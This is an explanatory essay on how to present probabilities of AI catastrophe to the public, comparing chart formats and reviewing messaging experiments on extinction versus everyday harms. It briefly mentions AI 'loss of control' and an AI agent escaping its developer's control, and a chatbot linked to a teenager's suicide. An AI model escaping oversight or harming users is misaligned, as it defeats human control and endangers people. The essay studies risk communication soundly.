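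Rare outcomes are a worse problem in an animated chart than in a static one, because whether a viewer sees them depends on luck. An outcome with a probability of 1 per cent has about a 60 per cent chance (0.99⁵⁰) of not appearing in 50 random frames. For an outcome with a probability of 0.1 per cent, the chance is 95 per cent. The same sampling error made people choose the gamble with the rare large loss after trying it a few times. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the 1 per cent outcome at least once, a viewer would need about 300 frames, which take two minutes at 0.4 seconds a frame. The 0.1 per cent outcome would take 20 minutes. Viewers who happen to see the disaster early may overestimate its probability, because one appearance in 50 frames suggests 2 per cent.

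Animation can also make formats that already work less effective. In *Animated Graphics for Comparing Two Risks*, 4,198 people chose between two cancer treatments with different side effects after seeing one of ten versions of an icon array. None of the animated versions improved their choices or knowledge compared with a still picture that grouped the coloured icons together, and most made them worse. More broadly, a later commentary on a large review of health numbers is titled *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*.

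### Logarithmic risk ladders

A *risk ladder* shows probabilities as heights on a vertical line so that readers can compare them. On a linear ladder, equal distances represent equal differences in probability. On a logarithmic ladder, each step up multiplies the probability by the same factor, usually ten. The next table gives heights on two ladders a metre tall. The linear one runs from zero to certainty, and the logarithmic one from one in 100 million to certainty.

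| Probability | Linear ladder | Logarithmic ladder |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 cm | 87.5 cm |
| 2% | 2 cm | 79 cm |
| 0.3% | 3 mm | 68 cm |
| 1 in 30 million | Too low to see | 6.5 cm |

Only the logarithmic ladder has room for all four, and charts of AI risk forecasts need that range. In the 2022 tournament, even leaving out people who answered zero, the highest superforecaster estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest. On a linear chart, most of their answers merge near zero, so the forecasters appear to agree.

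Readers may misread a logarithmic ladder by judging heights as if the scale were linear. They would think 2 per cent was only slightly more than 0.3 per cent, when it is nearly seven times as much, and that a 10 per cent chance was almost a certainty. Freeman and colleagues interviewed 29 people, including some doctors, about logarithmic scales, and 21 found them confusing or unfair. One complained that a 12 per cent risk had been "manipulated to look higher".

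The experiment that followed gave a milder result. People who saw a 12 per cent risk on a logarithmic ladder rated it 40 out of 100, and those who saw it on a linear ladder rated it 39. Both groups reported similar worry and understanding. Trust was slightly lower with the logarithmic ladder. Freeman and colleagues call that difference significant in their discussion, but in their results it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They couldn't analyse the 0.1 per cent risk because some participants had seen a faulty graphic, so the experiment doesn't show how people read logarithmic ladders for small risks, which are the main reason to use them.

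Logarithmic scales can mislead readers, however. In 2020, Alessandro Romano and colleagues showed Americans a graph of COVID-19 deaths and asked in which of two weeks deaths had risen more. About 84 per cent answered correctly with a linear scale and 41 per cent with a logarithmic one. The graph showed deaths over time, not probabilities, but readers of a logarithmic risk ladder must also understand that each equal step multiplies the value by the same factor. A designer who needs such a ladder should at least print the number beside each mark and say in words how many times larger one risk is than another.

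### The Bank of England's fan chart

Van der Bles and colleagues list nine ways to express uncertainty about a number, from a full probability distribution to an explicit denial that any uncertainty exists. For almost three decades from 1996, the Bank of England used one of the more precise formats, the *fan chart*, for its inflation forecast. The chart shows past inflation as a line that spreads into shaded bands for the future. The bands widen because distant quarters are harder to predict.

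To draw the fan, the Bank's economists chose the most likely rate of inflation for each future quarter and set the fan's width mainly from past forecast errors. The committee that sets interest rates then judged whether inflation was more likely to turn out above or below the most likely rate. The resulting curve for each quarter joined halves of two different bell curves, with a spread of σ₁ below the peak and σ₂ above it. The probability of inflation above the peak is σ₂ / (σ₁ + σ₂), which is 60 per cent if the upper spread is one and a half times the lower one.

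In later versions, the darkest band covered 30 per cent of the possibilities and the whole fan covered 90 per cent. According to notes beneath the chart, if the same economic circumstances occurred on 100 occasions, inflation would fall inside the fan on 90 of them. On the other ten it could fall anywhere in the white space outside, and readers couldn't tell from the chart how far outside it might be.

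Readers of a fan chart might well assume that outcomes far outside the fan are very unlikely. Susanne Tak and colleagues (2014) showed 140 people an uncertain boundary between two layers of earth, drawn in one of seven styles, and asked how likely it was to pass through various points. With every style, most people answered as if the probabilities followed a bell curve. If a fan covers 90 per cent of the outcomes on a bell curve, the chance of an outcome at least three times as far from the centre as the fan's edge is less than one in a million. For a heavy-tailed risk, that chance could be thousands of times higher. A fan chart of deaths from the invented hazard would cover 0 to 100 and would not show the possibility of 10 million deaths.

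In November 2021 the Bank expected inflation to peak at about 5 per cent the following spring. It reached 11.1 per cent in October 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove up energy prices. The Bank then asked Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. In April 2024 he recommended abolishing the fan charts because he thought they had weak conceptual foundations, told readers little that the Bank could not convey more directly, and attracted little public attention. He wanted the Bank to put less emphasis on its central forecast and to publish *scenarios*, which are estimates of what would happen to inflation and interest rates if particular things went differently.

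The Bank has since published scenarios beside its main forecast, including two in May 2025. In one, anxious households and businesses spent less and inflation fell faster. In the other, wage and price rises persisted for longer and the economy's capacity to produce grew more slowly. Readers can learn from these scenarios why inflation might miss the forecast and how the Bank might respond, which shading on a chart can't show.

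But the Bank presented the scenarios as illustrations and did not attach probabilities to them, which makes them much less useful to someone deciding how much to spend on a precaution. People also tend to find a story more believable when it has more detail, even though each added detail can only make it less probable. Even so, the objection to fan charts is stronger for AI catastrophes, because the Bank at least had years of forecast errors from which to set the fan's width. A forecaster who drew a smooth fan around the number of people AI might kill by 2050 would make guesses look like measurements. Scenarios could explain how a catastrophe might happen, as long as the probability of reaching a given severity appeared beside them.

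### A display for an AI forecast

A table may suit this purpose better than any of the charts, because very small numbers stay readable in it. In the example table below, each row is a hazard dimension and each column is a severity threshold. The figures, which are all invented, give the chance that AI causes at least one disaster of that size or larger by the end of 2050. The brackets show the same chance as a number of equally likely futures out of 10,000.

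| Hazard dimension | At least 50 deaths | At least 100,000 deaths | Over 10% of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 30% (3,000) | 0.5% (50) | 0.01% (1) |
| Biological misuse | 8% (800) | 3% (300) | 0.4% (40) |
| Loss of control | 4% (400) | 2% (200) | 1.2% (120) |

Cyberattack is by far the most likely to kill 50 people and the least likely to kill a tenth of humanity, while loss of control is the reverse. A ranking by either column alone would not show this.

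The hurricane trial provides some evidence for using separate rows, since people were better at identifying the main hazard when each hazard had its own grade. The COVID-19 research supports giving percentages together with frequencies out of 10,000, and the medical guide supports stating the time period. Using the same denominator throughout avoids the confusion that "1 in X" causes.

Support for the columns is weaker. They follow from the arithmetic of heavy-tailed risks, but none of these experiments tested whether lay readers understand that the futures counted in the right-hand column are also counted in the other two columns. A sentence above the table might explain this, but readers might skip it. The table has no total because the rows may overlap.

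The figures in the sketch don't show how much forecasters disagree. A designer could print the 10th and 90th percentiles of their answers under each probability, but that would double the table from 18 numbers to 36. It might be better to show the percentiles only when a reader selects a cell, though about half of the people in the experiment with intelligence reports never opened the extra information. A printed table could give the percentiles for the right-hand column alone, where forecasters are likely to disagree most.

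Colour would make the table quicker to read, but it would also influence how worried people feel. Two of the six people whom Freeman and colleagues interviewed about green, orange and red scales said without prompting that others could misinterpret the colours, for example by taking green to mean they needn't be careful. A designer who coloured the 0.01 per cent cell green would be reassuring people about the death of 800 million. Some readers might still welcome more guidance. When Freeman and colleagues asked 2,500 people whether a national COVID-19 tool should simply inform or try to change behaviour, 63 per cent leaned towards changing behaviour. If the aim is to inform, it is safer to leave the cells white and explain the largest differences in a sentence or two.

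Researchers could test the table by asking readers which hazard is most likely to kill a tenth of humanity and roughly how many times more likely it is than the others. They would need to ask about worry separately. In the COVID-19 experiment with risk ladders, people who saw a frequency rated the risk clearly higher than people who saw a percentage did, but were not significantly more worried.

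## Experiments with messages about AI's extreme and everyday harms

Other experiments have varied the harm itself rather than how its probability is expressed, giving some people messages about human extinction and others messages about lost jobs or biased software. Their results bear on a dispute that intensified in 2023, when an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" because AI already posed risks. *Big bang, low bar*, an article about public discussion of risk, discusses that editorial. Its title suggests the opposite principle, that the bigger a possible disaster is, the less probable it needs to be to deserve attention.

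Critics often say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. It might make individual readers worry less about harms such as biased software. It might also lead newspapers, funders and regulators to spend their limited time on extinction instead of present harms. Experimenters can test the effect on readers fairly easily, but the effect on institutions is harder to test.

### Extinction headlines and present harms

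Two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran the largest test of the effect on readers, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). They recruited 10,800 participants for three experiments in 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The first experiment, in February, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

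Each experiment had four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI's threats to humanity's existence. Another read five about its immediate dangers to society, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be the same across subjects.

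Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. For "capability", they said how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. For "likelihood", they judged whether it would happen within ten years, and for "impact", how significant it would be if it did. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average ratings.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
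|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
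| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if no headline affected anyone, three or four of the 69 tests would, on average, give a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance, so the researchers adjusted the p-values upwards.

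The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen, but most rose slightly. The exception was the impact rating, which fell by 0.42 points out of ten in the second experiment. That fall narrowly missed the threshold for statistical significance after adjustment and did not recur in the larger third experiment. A simple average of the two impact results is a fall of roughly 0.15 points, so a small distraction on that measure remains possible.

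The third experiment, with a sample of 4,800, showed no sign that five headlines about extinction make readers much less worried about present harms. This doesn't rule out an effect, but a sample that large limits how big the effect might be. Calculations from the unadjusted p-values suggest that the results are compatible with a fall of up to about 0.2 points in the rated likelihood or impact of immediate harms, and equally with a rise of 0.3 or more.

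The result is narrower than some people have taken it to be. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post, cites it as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true". In the University of Zurich's press release, Hoes said more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. Participants read five headlines and answered straight away, which is very different from seeing weeks of front-page coverage. They also rated each kind of harm separately, so they could give everything a high score, whereas a regulator with ten inspectors can't give every harm high priority.

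*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, makes a similar point. It accepts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what they show about funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make already documented harms less visible.

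There is a little evidence about newspapers. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) examined news from 27 countries and found that existential risk made up a small part of AI coverage, so it was hardly crowding out other subjects. Risks to society got the most coverage, followed by legal risks and risks to people's rights, then risks to thinking and risks from harmful content. But the study appeared in January 2025, long before Coxon's resignation, and the balance may have changed since.

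Hoes and Gilardi describe their results in terms of concern, but they measured perceived risk, and a person can think a harm is likely without worrying about it. They did not test whether participants understood the risks better. The first two experiments also included a petition for responsible AI, and the second asked about support for AI policies, but the published article focuses on the three ratings.

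The study's participants thought existential harms less likely than immediate ones, which is reasonable, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. The ten-point scale may have been too limited to show the difference between widespread job losses and the end of humanity. Or perhaps people don't think about the size of a disaster once it is bad enough. In either case, ranking the risks by multiplying these likelihood and impact ratings would put extinction near the bottom, even if it accounted for most of the expected deaths.

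### One victim or many

Extinction would leave no survivors to interview, and psychologists have long known that people respond more strongly to one identified victim than to many anonymous ones. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes an honours thesis in which Tabi Ward tested whether this holds for AI risks. The researchers wrote short stories about biased facial recognition, deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings), harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about a single victim and the other giving statistics on the scale of the problem. Each of 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read one story and rated their concern about AI risks before and after.

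Concern rose whichever story people read, but everyone read a story about AI harm, so some of the rise may have come from answering the same questions twice. The comparison between the two versions is sounder: people who read the statistics ended up 0.06 points less concerned than people who read about one victim (p = 0.016). With this many participants, that p-value implies a difference of at most about a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). The advice to use individual victims is therefore based on a real but very small advantage.

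The researchers attributed the advantage to vividness. Readers had rated how vivid the story they read was, and those ratings statistically accounted for 0.04 of the 0.06 points. The remaining 0.02 was too small to distinguish from zero. The other explanation they tested, a feeling of control over the risk, contributed almost nothing.

A chart caption in the online write-up describes the stories about individuals as less vivid than the statistics, which contradicts the text above it. The caption is almost certainly wrong. The study found that statistics lowered concern through their effect on vividness, and concluded that vividness makes people more worried. Both can be true only if readers found the statistics less vivid than the stories.

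Vividness may still not be the cause, because the researchers measured it but did not vary it independently. Readers might have called a story vivid because it upset them. A commenter on the write-up also warned that such studies are easy to overgeneralise and that very specific stories about AI risk seem to backfire.

The most compelling story was about a person killed or injured by a nerve agent that AI had designed. It was the only one set in an imagined future, while the others came from news reports. So a writer can make a disaster that hasn't happened compelling by describing one victim. But a story about one victim doesn't show how many others there might be, which is the most important fact about a chemical weapon. The version with statistics included that information and worried people slightly less. The study measured concern but not understanding, so we don't know which readers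 understood the danger better.

### An evening on extinction at Harvard

At the Harvard event in March 2026, Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI. After the talk, a moderator, Greg Kestin, put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and then the audience asked questions. Soares and Kestin also wrote *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, so Soares was helping to evaluate his own talk.

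The survey's median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but this was a move of only one answer range, from "40–60%" to "60–80%". Participants chose from seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares used the middle of each. The mean rose by only about six points. Of the 89 people who could be matched across both surveys, 54 chose the same range again, 29 chose a higher one and six chose a lower one.

The 70 per cent estimate covers permanent and severe disempowerment as well as extinction. Respondents were told to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", so their answers were conditional forecasts.

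Without a control group, we can't tell how much of the change came from the arguments. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel they ought to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. A comparison group that answered the same questions before and after a lecture on another subject would have given some idea of how much answers drift anyway. About 180 people attended and 129 answered the first survey, but 40 of those could not be matched to the second, and they may have been the least impressed.

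The audience was also unusual because its members had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Before the talk, 93 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When a polling company put the same statement to 1,001 American voters in 2023, 70 per cent agreed. In a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, only about 40 per cent did. The same talk might bore or annoy a different audience.

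The survey measured belief, confidence and support for making the issue a priority. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and by 0.8 points among people who had known only a little about the subject. Kestin and Soares suggest that this reflects greater clarity. It may, but people can become more confident in their answers without those answers improving, and the survey did not test what respondents had learned.

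### Failures that people notice

In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) studied what 960 Americans could imagine going wrong with a fictional chatbot called Waso. The researchers wrote 24 scenarios, many based on real incidents, to illustrate 12 *failure modes*, or recurring ways in which a system, its makers or its users cause harm. Half the participants saw only a task, such as looking for a nut-free recipe for an allergic friend, and had to think of a failure themselves. The others also read what happened. In the recipe scenario, Waso suggested a recipe containing nuts.

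The participants who had to imagine a failure mostly thought of bad answers. About 28 per cent of their replies mentioned poor-quality output and 27 per cent invented information. Few mentioned malicious use or companies collecting data in questionable ways, though both are common in reported incidents. Users can see a made-up fact on the screen, but not where the training data came from.

The harms people feared depended more on the task than on the technical fault. Li and colleagues classed two scenarios as failures of common sense, the nut recipe and a quiz question to which Waso answered that no African country begins with K. People feared injury from the recipe and the spread of false beliefs from the quiz answer. They named much the same harms whether or not they had been told what went wrong.

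Scenarios also brought out risks that general questions missed. When participants were asked for their overall opinion of AI's impact, 43 per cent of answers were entirely positive, and participants who mentioned any harm tended to mention lost jobs, environmental damage or a decline in critical thinking. When given a scenario, they added physical, financial and legal harms and judged most of them likely. In an earlier survey by Tolsdorf and colleagues without such scenarios, people thought most risks of chatbots unlikely. The samples differed, so the comparison is loose. Still, a pollster who asks an open question may conclude that people are unaware of a risk they would recognise immediately in context.

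The study measured participants' awareness of the harms, which is one part of understanding, and how likely they thought the harms were. When asked who should deal with the harms, 49 per cent named governments or regulators and 47 per cent named AI companies. The study did not ask about support for particular laws. Participants had far more experience of AI than the public, as 85 per cent had used ChatGPT, compared with 34 per cent of American adults in a Pew Research Center survey. Most scenarios also put the participant in the role of the user, which may have made it harder for participants to think of malicious users.

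None of the 24 scenarios was a catastrophe. They show how people reason about the failures they encounter, which do little to help them imagine an engineered pandemic or a loss of control. Participants also tended to think physical harms were less likely than other kinds. This matches the incidents reported so far, but someone who judged AI only by its visible mistakes would have no reason to consider extreme outcomes.

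### The case for talking about jobs and children

This attachment to everyday experience may be an opportunity for campaigners who want new laws. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigners should talk to the public about jobs and children instead of extinction, though they are themselves worried about extinction. They reason that when voters don't rank an issue among the country's important problems, lobbyists and officials decide it, which in the United States would probably favour fast development with few restrictions. Voters say they want AI regulated, but they rank AI well below war, climate change and unemployment.

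Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction don't change this:

- People protect themselves from reminders of death by avoiding or dismissing them.
- People underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of AI improving ever faster feels unrealistic.
- People engage less with dangers that have no connection to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

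All three come from research on other subjects, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of them for AI. Their example of a message that most people will probably dismiss is "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", which was the title of the Harvard talk. Of the 15 people there with little previous knowledge, nine raised their estimate afterwards and none lowered it. These answers don't support the theory, although people who chose to attend don't represent the general public and the group was small.

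In October 2025, researchers tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and picked the ones that would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Each person saw each message three or four times on average. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk scored lowest.

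This method is good at ranking messages, because people can't call all of them excellent. But the scores are relative, so one theme would come first and another last whether all 18 messages would get people to sign petitions or none would. The test therefore doesn't support the paper's stronger claim that existential risk fails to mobilise people. It also measured only which message people thought would move them, without testing whether they would act on it.

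Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said on a subject. One badly received message about an AI therapist lowered the score of the whole mental health theme, which would otherwise have been around zero, meaning that people picked its messages as best about as often as worst. A better message about extinction might also have scored higher, although theme mattered more than style in the study. The abstract says existential risk came last "across all demographics", but it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

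The focus groups complicate the case for messages about jobs. People cared a lot about their work, but they rarely connected the threat to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Concern doesn't explain the ranking either. In the authors' survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, 57 per cent were worried about AI's effect on jobs and 60 per cent about its effect on relationships. The authors also report that around 60 per cent of people in various polls are concerned about losing control of AI. If people are about equally concerned about all three, the difference must come from what they think they or their politicians could do.

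Laws prompted by everyday harms could also guard against catastrophes. Google searches about AI regulation rose noticeably after reports in August 2025 of a teenager's suicide following conversations with a chatbot, but not after earlier warnings of extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues think public anger over such cases could lead to compulsory safety tests, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, which would also help against more dangerous systems. They accept that the resulting laws might go no further than parental controls. An age limit on chatbots may protect teenagers, but it would not stop a terrorist from designing a pathogen or prevent an AI agent from escaping its developer's control.

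### The case for including the worst outcomes

A campaign that mentions only AI's effects on jobs and children can leave people misinformed even if every sentence is accurate. If AI risk is heavy-tailed, most of the expected harm comes from outcomes the campaign never mentions, so its audience would misjudge both how much is at stake and which precautions matter. A voter who thought the problem was unemployment might reasonably prefer retraining grants to safety tests. People might also trust the campaigners less if they later learned that extinction had been their main worry.

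Silence wouldn't keep the idea from the public anyway. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog essay, reports a Yahoo News survey by YouGov from October 2025, eleven months before Hubinger's statement. Of the 1,770 American adults surveyed, 53 per cent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63 per cent thought AI would probably become too advanced for people to control.

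A newer poll, by Public First for POLITICO, questioned 2,064 American adults from 13 to 15 September 2026, the week after that statement. It found that 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk of advanced AI someday destroying humanity, including 17 per cent who called this almost certain, 20 per cent who saw a significant risk and 26 per cent who saw a moderate one. The two polls asked different questions, so they don't support SmarterArticles' conclusion that belief "rose on cue". Someone who puts the probability of extinction at 5 per cent could well call the risk moderate and also say that extinction is unlikely. A pollster would need to repeat the 2025 question to find out whether the warnings changed opinion.

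We also don't know what "likely" meant to the people who chose it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier survey, the typical college graduate gave a very low probability, which also changed enormously with the format. Opinion may have changed completely by 2025, but it's more likely that many people have a general sense of danger and no settled probability. That makes the polls weaker evidence of a firm belief. It is also a reason to tell people more, because a vague fear of extinction leaves them unable to judge which disasters are most plausible, how soon they might come or what would prevent them.

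Worry about AI, policy views and action can also differ widely. In September 2026, 48 per cent of Public First's respondents wanted AI development paused, while 31 per cent wanted it to continue. Yet in February, a London march that its organisers called the largest ever held about AI safety drew only around 300 people. SmarterArticles also points out that AI was not among the 16 worries listed in a March Gallup survey, but this is weak evidence of indifference because respondents could only choose from the list.

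Campaigners may not have to choose between near and remote harms if they can make a remote harm feel near. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports two experiments, one on science funding and one on cyberattacks on satellites, in which people used AI to simulate how a distant problem might affect their own lives. Both simulations made the problem feel closer than a description written by experts did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. Some people who imagined a day of satellite disruption also realised for the first time how much their payments and navigation depended on satellites.

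Attitudes to policy changed less consistently. Compared with the experts' description, the simulation shifted attitudes by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding. Neither experiment was about AI catastrophe. A personal simulation of an AI catastrophe, like any detailed scenario, would need to be presented with its probability.

A risk profile could also present everyday and extreme harms together. None of these experiments compared a profile of AI risks with a single figure such as "more than 10 per cent", so the hurricane trial is still the best evidence on that comparison. Researchers could run a similar trial for AI, with a third group who read only about jobs and children. They would have to ask all three groups which harms could kill the most people, how worried they felt and which laws they would support, because a message that ranked first on one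 question could easily rank last on another.
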